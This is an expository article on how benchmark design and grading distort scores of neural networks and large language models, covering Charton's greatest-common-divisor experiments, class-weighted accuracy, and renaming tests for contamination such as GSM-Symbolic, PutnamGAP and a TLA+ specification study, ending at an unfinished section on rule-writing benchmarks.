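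Their grading put the fields, tables and conditions in alphabetical order and then required an exact match. It still rejected at least one correct answer. For the question of which state bordering Pennsylvania has the largest population, the reference query sorts the states by population and keeps the first. The network's query finds the largest population and then selects the states that have it, which gives the same result unless two states tie.

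Running both queries and comparing the results avoids this error but can mark a wrong query as correct. If Professor Smith happens to teach all the Friday courses and no others, a query for Smith's courses and a query for Friday courses return the same list. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes two alternatives. One compares the queries clause by clause and ignores the order within each clause. The other generates more databases on which a wrong query is likely to give a different result from the reference, such as one where Smith also teaches on Mondays.

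## Weighting the test cases: the greatest common divisor example

A test score depends on how often each kind of problem appears, even when the problems are new and the grading is correct. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) showed how large this effect can be on a task whose problems fall into natural classes.

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeatedly replacing the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller. Starting from 18 and 12, this gives 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, so the greatest common divisor is 6. The answer doesn't depend on how the numbers are written, but a network receives them as digits in some base. In base 10, 160 becomes the tokens 1, 6 and 0. In base 30, it becomes 5 and 10, because 160 is 5 × 30 + 10.

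Charton trained four-layer transformers on random pairs of numbers up to one million, generating new pairs throughout training. He tested them on two sets of 100,000 pairs each. The first contains random pairs like those in training. The second contains about 1,000 pairs for each greatest common divisor from 1 to 100. To make a pair whose greatest common divisor is 15, for example, the generator draws two numbers with no common divisor above 1 and multiplies both by 15.

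In base 10, the model was right on 84.7% of the random pairs but on only 13 of the 100 divisors.

### Reading divisors from the last digits

The model gave almost all pairs with the same greatest common divisor the same answer. That answer was correct for 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100, and wrong for the other 87 divisors. All 13 are products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10, so a number's last digits show whether it is divisible by any of them. The last digit is enough for 2, 5 and 10, and the last two are enough for 4 and 25, but divisibility by 3 depends on every digit.

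Charton found that the model outputs the largest of these learned divisors that divides both numbers. The table shows the results of this procedure for several pairs.

| Pair | Greatest common divisor | Answer from the learned procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 160 and 120 | 40 | 40 |
| 102,375 and 102,390 | 15 | 5 |
| 21 and 14 | 7 | 1 |
| 90 and 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 64 and 96 | 32 | 16 |

In the second pair, the last digits, 5 and 0, show that 5 divides both numbers. The first number is odd, which rules out 2, and the second ends in 90, which rules out 25. Both numbers are also multiples of 3, but their last digits don't show it, so the model answers 5. The model fails on the last pair for a different reason. The greatest common divisor is 32, which is a product of 2s, but the model had not learned it.

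### Where the 84.7% comes from

Two random numbers are both multiples of *k* with probability 1/*k*². Their greatest common divisor is exactly *k* if, after dividing both by *k*, no common divisor above 1 remains. The probability of this is the same for every *k*, so call it *c*. The probability of divisor *k* is then *c*/*k*². These probabilities must add up to 1, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so *c* is 6/π², or about 0.608:

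P(divisor *k*) = 6/(π²*k*²).

About 60.8% of random pairs therefore have a greatest common divisor of 1, and 15.2% have a greatest common divisor of 2. Pairs with a greatest common divisor above 10 make up only 5.8% of random pairs but 90% of the evenly spread test set.

If *a*ₖ is the model's accuracy on pairs with divisor *k* and *w*ₖ is the share of such pairs in the test, then

score = Σ *w*ₖ · *a*ₖ.

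In base 10, *a*ₖ is close to 1 for the 13 learned divisors and close to 0 for the rest. On random pairs, the expected score is therefore

(6/π²) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/25 + … + 1/10,000) ≈ 0.608 × 1.387 ≈ 84.3%,

which is close to the measured 84.7%. On the evenly spread test set, every weight is 1/100 and the same accuracies give 13%.

An appendix to Charton's paper gives a theoretical value of 88.6% for base 10, but its formula for bases with two prime factors is wrong. The error is larger for base 15, where the formula gives 80.3% but direct summation gives 71.2%, close to the measured score of 71.7%.

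### Other bases and larger models

The base determines which divisors the last digits reveal, and therefore the score.

| Base | Prime factors | Random pairs correct | Divisors correct, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 61.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 96.8% | 38 |

A program that always answers 1 would score 60.8% on random pairs, only one point below the base-11 model. The base-420 model looks almost perfect on random pairs but fails on 62 of the 100 divisors.

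Making the model larger did not help. In base 30, a one-layer transformer with fewer than 300,000 parameters scored 93.3%, and a 24-layer one with 714 million scored 93.4%. In base 31, which is prime, models of every size scored about 61%.

### Small primes learned late and suddenly

With longer training, models using large bases sometimes learned divisors that the last digits do not reveal. One base-1000 model had learned 13 divisors after about 25 million training pairs and then stopped improving. After 56 million pairs, it was still right on only 0.2% of pairs whose greatest common divisor was 3, but 1.5 million pairs later it was right on 93% of them. It then learned multiples of 3, which brought the total to 22 divisors.

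Such jumps resemble grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to solve new problems long after it has memorised its training set. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a one-layer transformer learned to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It memorised its 3,763 training pairs after about 500 passes through them, but its error on new pairs fell sharply only after 9,000 to 14,000 passes. Charton's models are similar only in that they improved suddenly after a long plateau. They saw new pairs throughout training, so they had no fixed training set to memorise.

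Learning a small prime raises accuracy on random pairs much more than it raises the number of divisors the model predicts correctly. In base 2023, whose prime factors are 7 and 17, learning 2, 3 and 4 raised accuracy from 63% to 91%, but the model still predicted only 16 divisors correctly.

### Changing the training pairs

In random pairs up to a million, 90% of the numbers are above 100,000, so the training data contains almost no easy problems, such as finding the greatest common divisor of 6 and 9. Charton therefore drew the training numbers from a log-uniform distribution, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. A further experiment also made large divisors more common, with the probability of divisor *k* proportional to 1/*k* instead of 1/*k*². The test sets stayed the same. The table gives the results for base 10.

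| Training pairs | Random pairs correct | Divisors correct, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7% | 13 |
| Log-uniform numbers | 97.6% | 48 |
| Log-uniform numbers and divisors | 94.3% | 65 |

The two measures rank the last two models differently. The model trained with more large divisors was right on 17 more divisors but did worse on random pairs, where most divisors are small. With both changes, the best models in larger bases were right on 91 divisors, missing only the nine primes from 59 to 97.

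Making all divisors from 1 to 100 equally common in training raised the count further, to as many as 99 in some bases. But a high count can be misleading. One base-1000 model trained this way reached 95 divisors but was right on only 43% of pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1, 74% of those where it is 2, and 85% of those where it is 3. Together, these make up 83% of random pairs. Even with no other errors, the model would have scored only about 60% on random pairs, no better than always answering 1.

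Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, counted the divisors a model got right because they considered accuracy on random pairs too optimistic. They found that repeating training examples helped. After about a billion training examples, counting repeats, models that had seen the same 25 million pairs about 42 times each got 62 divisors right on average, compared with 27 for models that had seen each pair only once.

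### A shortcut or an incomplete rule?

The base-10 model's procedure has two parts. The first sorts pairs by the factors of 2 and 5 that both numbers share. The last digits determine these factors exactly, so this part is correct for 2s and 5s, and the model extends it by learning another prime. Charton compares the process to a sieve, which would eventually cover every divisor.

The second part chooses an answer for each group. If neither 2 nor 5 is a common factor of the two numbers, their greatest common divisor could be 1, 3, 7, 9 or many other numbers. The model answers 1, which is right for about 84% of such pairs.

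An experiment that made divisors equally common in training suggests that the model answers 1 because 1 is frequent. A base-10 model trained this way still sorted pairs by their 2s and 5s, but its answer for this group changed from 1 to 11 or 19 and then to 73 over three successive checks. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then 4%, while the number of divisors it predicted correctly stayed at 14 or 15. The sorting is therefore an incomplete rule, but the choice of answer is a shortcut that works because small divisors are common.

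The long Collatz step, which Charton and Narayanan (2025) studied in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, is a closer example of a purely incomplete rule. It starts from an odd number *n*, applies (3*n* + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again. From 13, this gives 20, 10 and 5, so the answer is 5. A base-11 model had learned only the cases with one or two applications of (3*n* + 1)/2 and a single halving. These cases make up 1/4 and 1/8 of odd numbers, which together explain the model's 37% accuracy. When a number needed a second halving, the model usually stopped too early, for example answering 10 for 13.

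Charton and Narayanan conclude that their models learned real mathematical properties of the problem but no general algorithm. The best models scored 99.7% but failed whenever the first loop was long enough. Making long first loops more common in training reduced accuracy to almost zero in odd bases and brought no consistent gain in even ones.

A much clearer shortcut appears in Lowry-Duda (2025), *Studying number theory with deep learning*. The task was to decide whether a number is squarefree, meaning that no square above 1 divides it. The model received the number's remainders after division by each of the first 100 primes and scored 70.6%, while always answering yes would score 60.8%. Answering yes for odd numbers and no for even ones gives 70.3%, and a model that saw only the remainders for 2 and 3 scored 70.1%. This parity rule fails for 6, which is even but squarefree, and for 9, which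 is odd but not squarefree. Lowry-Duda distinguishes predicting the answer in this way from computing it.

A high score would also not have shown that the network had learned the rule, because a program that checks only for small squares such as 4, 9 and 25 would be right about 96.7% of the time.

### Reporting accuracy by class

A tester can avoid these problems by dividing the cases into classes, drawing enough cases from each and reporting the accuracy for each class. Random sampling is an inefficient way to collect enough cases from the rare classes. A test of 100,000 random pairs has only about six with divisor 97, too few for a reliable estimate, whereas Charton's second test set has about 1,000. Readers can then combine the class accuracies using whatever weights suit the intended use. Anyone who publishes an average should state the weights and give the score that always answering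 1, or another trivial strategy, would get under the same weights.

The classes have to separate the cases where the rule and a suspected partial procedure give different answers from the cases where they agree. Sorting Charton's pairs by the size of the numbers would have revealed little, because large and medium-sized numbers have nearly the same mix of divisors. The base-10 model would have scored about 84% in almost every size class.

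The steps of the calculation can suggest better classes of test cases. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers to halve even numbers and turn odd numbers *n* into 3*n* + 1. In bases 2, 8 and 16, models with slightly too little training data were almost perfect on even numbers but much worse on odd ones. In bases 8 and 16, they were also less accurate on odd numbers in which a carry could pass through more digits in a row. In base 6, where the carry from each digit depends only on that digit, accuracy was similar on odd and even numbers. Models needed only about 400 training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6, compared with about 6,000 in base 8.

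When a test covers several tasks, each task needs its own score in addition to the average. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small transformers on up to 16 whole-number tasks, including the greatest common divisor. On numbers longer than those in training, the average accuracy with all 16 tasks was 9.8%, but accuracy on addition, subtraction, multiplication and adding one was zero.

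## Renaming tests on large language models

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the training data or could at least inspect it. They usually can't do either with a large language model from a commercial lab. Such models learn from vast amounts of web text, which may include a public benchmark and its solutions, so a model may get a problem right because it has memorized the answer. Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard to detect directly. Some methods check the probability a model assigns to a text, but *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) reports that these do little better than chance at telling training texts from similar texts outside the training data.

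Evaluators rename the variables in a problem, usually to familiar words or letters, or generate a new version of it, and then compare the model's scores on the original and changed versions. If the model scores lower on the changed version, they usually conclude that it had relied on memory or surface patterns.

This conclusion holds only if the new version is as hard as the old one, both are graded the same way, and the drop is larger than chance would produce. Any of these conditions can fail in practice. A steady score does not prove reasoning either. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that nobody can show that a model's training data excludes the test problems, even when they are regenerated.

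### Word problems from templates

GSM8K is a popular collection of grade-school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables and adding conditions that keep the questions sensible. They generated 50 versions of each template, making 50 test sets of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them. In another experiment, they added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. The table gives the accuracy of five models, in percent.

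| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers did, and adding irrelevant clauses lowered it far more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitated solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

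Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) accepted that all 25 models did significantly worse when questions included irrelevant clauses, but disputed most of the other findings. The variation in a model's score between the 50 test sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had found striking, could be due to chance. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 questions, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The scores of Gemma2-9b-it had a standard deviation of 3 points, less than this formula predicts.

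Some of the new questions were also harder than the originals. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print as an example, the total number of toys ranges from 100 to 500, compared with 62 in the original question. Ivanova and colleagues measured how reliably two small models add numbers of different sizes. They estimated that using numbers closer to the original would raise Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three sums in this question right from 82.1% to 86.6%, a gain of 4.5 points. The model's total drop on the benchmark was 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B, the estimated gain was only 0.8 points.

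Harder arithmetic probably does not explain every drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues later checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% correct on the new questions. With three calculations per question, that difference would account for less than two points of the model's eight-point drop.

When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better. The two largest differences, for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, are doubtful because the results table gives each model exactly the same score and standard deviation on the new questions as its instruction-tuned version, although the two versions had scored very differently on the original questions. Seven selected models, taken together, showed weak evidence of a decline.

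Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that their standard was different from the critics'. They argued that someone who understands a question should be able to solve it again after the names change, so the relevant quantity is the probability of solving the renamed version given success on the original. This probability is 1 for a perfect reasoner, and it was lower for Gemma2-9b on many questions. They granted that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. Their standard is useful because it compares each question with a renamed version of itself, but it also counts every random slip as a failure of understanding.

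These results come from 2024 models, and GPT-4o's score already fell very little when names and numbers changed. Newer models mostly handle changes of wording well, though Claude Opus 4.1 did much worse on the SimpleLogic problems when random strings replaced the words. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the people, places and other entities in documents with fictitious ones and tested how well nine models reasoned about the altered documents. All nine did significantly worse when the replacement changed the correct answer. When the answer stayed the same, only three did significantly worse, and the changes in score ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 1.5.

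### A paired comparison on 100 problems

Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a model solves 80 of 100 problems in their original form and 75 after renaming. The two scores alone don't show whether the drop is more than chance. Determining that requires comparing the model's results on each problem before and after renaming.

| | Right after renaming | Wrong after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 72 | 8 |
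| Wrong originally | 3 | 17 |

The result changed on 11 problems. If renaming made no difference, each of these would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 11 + 55 + 165) / 2¹¹ = 464 / 2,048 ≈ 0.23.

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads in 11 tosses. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. Chance would produce a difference at least this large almost one time in four, so the drop is not evidence of an effect. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 11.4 points.

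The same two scores can come from other splits.

| Right only originally | Right only after renaming | Probability under chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6% |
| 8 | 3 | 23% |
| 15 | 10 | 42% |

A five-point drop in accuracy after renaming is not significant at the usual 5% level on a test of 100 problems, even if no problem improves. On 1,000 problems, the same drop could come from 80 problems that the model gets right only before renaming and 30 that it gets right only after. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 100,000 tests.

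### New names and new settings in competition problems

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) introduced PutnamGAP, a benchmark large enough for such comparisons. It contains 1,051 problems from the 1938 to 2024 Putnam Competitions, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The October 2026 version adds five variants of each problem and covers 18 models.

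Four variants change only the names of variables and parameters. In a problem about the shape of a buoy, for example, V stands for the volume and r for the radius.

| Kind of name | Instead of V | Instead of r |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | volume | radius |
| Unrelated | calendar | monument |
| Misleading | surfacearea | perimeterlength |
| Garbled | mnbvcxza | qzxwvtnp |

The fifth variant changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof. The original buoy includes two cones, and the rewritten one has a single cone of half the height. A solver can still write down the surface area and the volume, eliminate one variable, differentiate and check the endpoints.

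A pipeline built on OpenAI's o3 model produces such variants. It turns the official solution into a graph of intermediate claims and labels each step with its method. It then replaces a starting object, carries the change through the graph and writes a new question for the new result. Five runs of o3 check each variant, and all five must accept it twice in a row. Hao and colleagues also checked a tenth of the accepted variants by hand and found no substantive errors.

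The next table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points. The last row gives averages calculated from the paper's results for all 18 models.

| Model | Original accuracy | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | −3.1 | −4.1 | −5.6 | −5.4 | −14.9 |
| o3 | 51.5% | +1.3 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −4.7 | −12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8% | −0.2 | −3.8 | −1.9 | −5.2 | −15.2 |
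| o4-mini | 41.5% | +1.5 | −3.2 | −3.0 | −1.1 | −12.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | −3.5 | −4.3 | −4.8 | −5.1 | −12.7 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −3.4 |
| Average of all 18 | 28.3% | −0.8 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −10.0 |

No kind of renaming lowered any model's score by more than 5.6 points, while a new setting lowered scores by up to 15.2. The median drop from a new setting was about 12 points in these results, although the paper's text gives 10.3.

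The small losses from renaming are also poor evidence that the models memorised the text. Descriptive names disrupt the original wording about as much as garbled names do, but they lower scores by less than a point on average. Unless the descriptive names helped enough to offset a loss from disrupted memorisation, most of the loss from garbled names must come from the names themselves.

Hao and colleagues prefer a different measure, the share of originally solved problems that a model fails after the change. Across all models, it is 30% for descriptive names, 36% for garbled ones and 57% for new settings. The measure leaves out problems that a model solves only after the change. The models originally solved about 28% of the problems, so failing 30% of those would by itself lower accuracy by more than 8 points. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points with descriptive names, so the models must have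 gained almost as many problems as they lost. Most of this measure therefore reflects unstable answers rather than an effect of renaming.

### Whether the new settings are harder

A new setting can make a problem harder even if the plan stays the same. The answer to the original buoy problem is a height-to-radius ratio of (2/5)√5. In the rewritten problem, the ratio is a root of

15*x*³ − 32*x*² + 96*x* − 128 = 0,

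or about 1.552. Both solutions follow the same five steps, but the second leads to messier algebra.

To control for difficulty, Hao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to compare each original with its rewrite, without labeling which was which. It rated 537 pairs as equally difficult, 487 rewrites as harder and 27 as easier. On the 537 equal pairs, average accuracy fell from 21.5% to 18.1%, a loss of 3.4 points instead of 10. Renaming lowered average accuracy on the same problems by at most 2.0 points. On 333 pairs of similar length, the new setting lowered accuracy by 5.6 points and renaming by at most 3.1.

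New settings reduce performance more than new names do, but much of the difference in the main results probably comes from harder problems. The paper acknowledges that difficulty may contribute to the size of the drop, but still describes transferring a proof plan to a new setting as the main remaining weakness of current models. The results for the equally difficult pairs support the weaker claim that this transfer causes some additional errors.

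The 18 models date from 2025 or earlier. Hao and colleagues also tested the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a sample of 100 problems. Its score fell by between 3.5 points with descriptive names and 11.8 points with garbled ones, and by 23.7 points with new settings. Some calls failed, so the comparison for new settings covers only 76 problems. Of these, the model solved 24 only in the original setting and 6 only in the new one, a split that chance would produce about once in 700 tests. The 8-point loss from misleading names could be due to chance. The loss from garbled names had a 2.1% probability of arising by chance, which is weak evidence among five comparisons.

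In another experiment, the group took problems that a model had solved in the original but failed in a variant, and gave it the beginning of an expert's solution. After renaming, the model solved 90 problems only with this help and 28 only without it. For new settings, the help made no significant difference. The beginning of the model's own earlier solution, with the names changed to match, did not help significantly either. If renaming had merely made the model lose track of a method it knew, the beginning of its own solution should have helped.

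### Reworded theorems and misleading code

Experts can also reword a problem so that it looks different but requires the same mathematics. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, did this for 30 problems from a benchmark in which models write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One problem defines a set as all weighted averages of three points and asks for a proof that it equals a certain triangle. The reworded version asks for a proof that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points. (A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.)

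Goedel-Prover-V2, the most accurate model in Yuan and colleagues' main results, solved six problems only in the original wording and none only in the new wording. The corresponding counts were 4 and 0 for DeepSeek-R1, 2 and 1 for GPT-5.4, and 4 and 2 for six other systems. Yuan and colleagues note that the differences all favor the original wording and conclude that current provers depend on how a problem is presented.

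McNemar's test gives probabilities of 3% for the split of 6 to 0, 12.5% for 4 to 0 and 69% for 4 to 2. One result below 5% among 14 systems is not surprising. The systems are also not independent, since several are versions of the same model and all were tested on the same 30 problems. The rewording itself may also affect the results, because the new version of the triangle problem requires the solver to know or prove what the smallest convex set looks like. MathAdv is reasonably designed but has too few reworded problems to support a firm conclusion.

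In program code, names often describe what the code does, so a wrong name can mislead the reader. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tests how well small open models predict the output of 20 short functions, using tasks that another group had given to 50 computer science students. It compares the original names with meaningless names and misleading ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

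| | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 |
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |

Meaningless names barely lowered the two strongest models' scores, but misleading names lowered them by 11 to 12 points, so testing only one kind would have given the wrong idea of the other's effect. DeepSeek's model lost about 20 points on JavaScript functions but only 5 on Python ones. Each score is based on 500 answers about only 20 functions, so a few unusual functions could produce much of the effect.

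In PutnamGAP, by contrast, misleading names hurt performance no more on average than garbled ones. Most of the models tested were much larger, and a variable's name in a formula reveals less than a function's name in a program, so either difference could explain the result.

The size of the drop after renaming does not always reflect how much a model has memorised. *Reveree* (2026) tested AI agents on security exercises that require analysing a program to find a hidden string. Models could recall some of these strings from the exercise descriptions alone in one public collection, picoCTF. Yet renaming and rewording those exercises changed the success rate by at most 5 points for any model. The rate fell further on another collection, NYU-CTF, where the researchers found minimal recall.

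### Renaming formal specifications

Bisharat and colleagues tested the renaming method itself. They used TLA+, a language in which engineers describe how a system behaves over time to find design errors before building it. A specification lists the system's variables, its possible starting states and the steps that may change the variables. A program called TLC explores every state that a small version of the system can reach and checks whether the required properties hold.

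TLA+ is well suited to renaming tests. TLC can confirm that a renamed specification still passes its checks and can compare the behaviour of two specifications that use different names. There are also few public TLA+ specifications, and a model may have seen them in training.

The tasks come from TLA+-Bench, a benchmark in which a model reads an English description and writes a specification. The benchmark then runs TLC with a configuration file made for the human-written reference specification, which the model never sees. Bisharat and colleagues replaced the author-chosen names in each reference specification with random ones, keeping their lengths the same because the layout of a TLA+ formula affects its meaning. They changed the description and the configuration file to match and kept the 111 tasks whose reference specifications still passed all checks after the renaming.

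Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 each wrote five specifications for each version of each task. Renaming lowered the share of correct specifications from 28.3% to 18.2% for Claude and from 9.2% to 7.0% for GPT-5. Claude's results got worse on 18 tasks and better on two, a split that would occur by chance in about four of 10,000 tests. This is usually interpreted to mean that a third of Claude's score on this benchmark came from memory.

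### Hidden required names

The configuration file refers to properties by name. In one task, several processes wait for each other at a barrier, and the file lists the properties `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty` for TLC to check. The description explains how the barrier works but mentions neither name. A specification that describes the barrier correctly therefore fails if it uses other names for its properties.

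A model has some chance of guessing the original names, since many TLA+ authors use `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty` is a natural choice for a barrier. Renaming replaces these with `Octvcq` and `Bvwcdylhaazalut`, which no model can guess, whether or not it has seen the original file.

Of the 111 tasks, 78 have at least one such hidden name. Claude's accuracy on them fell from 11.3% to zero. On the 33 tasks whose descriptions include every required name, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 61.2%, and the confidence interval for this drop includes zero. The tasks with hidden names account for about 8 of the 10 points that Claude lost overall.

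Other checks also suggested that memory was not the main cause. The group showed Claude the first part of each published file and asked it to continue. Claude reproduced a run of at least 50 tokens for 46 of the files, but renaming lowered its accuracy less on those tasks (8.7 points) than on the rest (11.1 points). The long runs were also weak evidence of memory, because Claude produced them for 25 of the renamed copies, which exist nowhere online. Claude did about as well with random new names as with readable ones, scoring 19.7% and 20.0% on the 77 tasks that allowed this comparison. The grading requires exact names, and Claude cannot guess a new name that the description does not mention, even a sensible one.

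### Grading by behaviour

Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same specifications again without requiring particular names. Their program looks for a way to match the variables and constants of the model's specification one-to-one with those of the reference. It then checks two things under the same matching:

- Everything the model's system can do, the reference system can do too, and the required properties hold.
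- Everything the reference system can do, the model's specification allows.

The second check is needed because a system that never moves would pass the first. In the barrier task, all five of Claude's specifications for the renamed version failed under the old grading and passed under the new grading.

The new grading works for 90 of the tasks. The table compares the results on these, in percent.

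| Model and grading | Original | Renamed | Drop in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, by name | 31.8 | 21.3 | 10.4 | 4.7 to 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, by behaviour | 38.4 | 35.3 | 3.1 | −0.9 to 7.3 |
| GPT-5, by behaviour | 10.9 | 10.9 | 0.0 | −3.6 to 3.3 |

Most of Claude's drop therefore came from the grading. The remaining 3.1 points may be due to chance, but a real loss of several points is also possible.

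The old grading was too lenient in other cases. TLC checks each property as the model's specification defines it, so a model can define `TypeOK` as always true and pass that check. The new grading avoids this by using the reference's own definitions, but it wrongly rejects some correct specifications, such as one that stores a value as "true" or "false" where the reference uses 1 or 0. If every specification that passed only the old grading were counted as correct, Claude's drop would be 5.1 points. In a validation test, the new grading accepted all 90 renamed references and rejected all 105 deliberately altered ones. The test did not include correct specifications with a very different structure, so it cannot show how often the new grading rejects those.

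### Separating memory from the cost of new names

Even with fair grading, a model may score lower after renaming because it had memorized the original test or because unfamiliar names are harder for it to process. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows what data Claude and GPT-5 were trained on, so the group used open models whose exposure to the original test they could control.

They split the 111 tasks randomly into halves and further trained two copies of Gemma 4 31B, one on each half. Both copies also trained on the same 292 other tasks. Each test task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. Memory of the extra training can only help the copy that saw the task, while both copies have to handle the new names. Accuracy in percent, graded by behaviour, was as follows.

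| | Trained on the task | Not trained on the task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 22.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| New names | 17.1 | 12.7 | 4.4 |
| Cost of renaming | 4.9 | 1.3 | 3.6 |

The extra training raised the score by 8.0 points with the original names and by 4.4 with new ones. The 3.6-point difference estimates how much of the benefit is lost when the names are replaced. The 1.3-point drop in the middle column cannot come from memory of the extra training, so it estimates how much working with new names lowers the score.

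Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals that include zero. For two copies of another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the loss of memory lowered the score by 3.3 points, and the interval again just includes zero. But new names lowered it by 4.9 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 8.4. Renaming can therefore lower a score even on tasks that a model never saw in its extra training. Random names split into more tokens and made some outputs hit the length limit, but the drop was even larger, at 9.8 points, on the shorter tasks where no output hit the limit.

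The group also calculated a more sensitive measure, the average log-probability that each model assigned to the tokens of the reference specification, and it gave clearer evidence of memorization. For Qwen, training on a task raised this average by 0.34 with the original names but by only 0.18 with new ones. The gain was smaller with new names on all 110 tasks tested. It was smaller even for keywords and operators, which renaming leaves unchanged, so the original names had helped the model recall the rest of the text.

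These experiments trained the models on each task and its description three times. Ordinary contamination is more likely to involve the specification file alone. Training on the files alone raised the probability the models assigned to the reference text but had no measurable effect on correctness. Bisharat and colleagues note that their method adjusts only a small number of weights and may understate how much a model retains from its original training.

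A drop after renaming can therefore come from memorization, from grading that depends on names, or from the added difficulty of unfamiliar names. The better grading removed the grading problem from Claude's result. Nobody can divide the remaining 3.1 points between the other two causes without knowing what Claude saw in training.

### Controls for a renaming test

The evaluator first has to confirm that renaming has not changed the problem. Of 146 specifications that the ALIAS group renamed automatically, 35 failed the checks afterwards. Renaming can also corrupt descriptions. One author had used "By" as an identifier, so replacing it everywhere would have changed "as described by Dobre and Suri" to "as described Yf Dobre and Suri". If the evaluator also changes the numbers, the new ones should be about as hard to calculate with. *Beyond Compression* (2026) does this with digit-preserving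 changes, and tests rewording separately. This precaution matters because, according to the survey in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026), models given new numbers often fail at the arithmetic itself.

Grading should accept any correct answer, whatever names it uses. If it can't, the problem has to state every name it requires, or the evaluator has to report problems with unstated required names separately. Stating the names can give away part of the answer, since the model can see from a list of required properties what it has to prove or define.

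It also helps to run the original problems twice. When Hao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times on the same 87 unchanged problems, it scored 43.7%, 43.7% and 40.2%. Renaming would have to change the score by more than that to show an effect. The original and renamed sets should both include the problems the model failed at first. The Reveree test used only exercises a model had already solved, so the score could only stay the same or fall, and the model would probably have failed some of them in a second run even without renaming.

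To find out why a score fell, evaluators can compare scores under descriptive, random and misleading names, and include a model whose prior exposure to each problem is known. If renaming changes the result on 11% of problems, as in the invented example, a test with one answer per problem needs about 950 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of three points. TLA+-Bench has only 403 specifications that TLC can check.

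## Checking the rules a model writes

Some benchmarks give a model labelled examples and ask it to write the rule that explains them. The tester can read and run the rule, so this seems more direct than asking for answers. But a checker that runs the rule only on the examples in the question accepts anything that labels them correctly, including a list of the examples with their labels. Unlike the derivative check for integrals, this check covers only a few of the cases the rule applies to.

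### Trains going east and west

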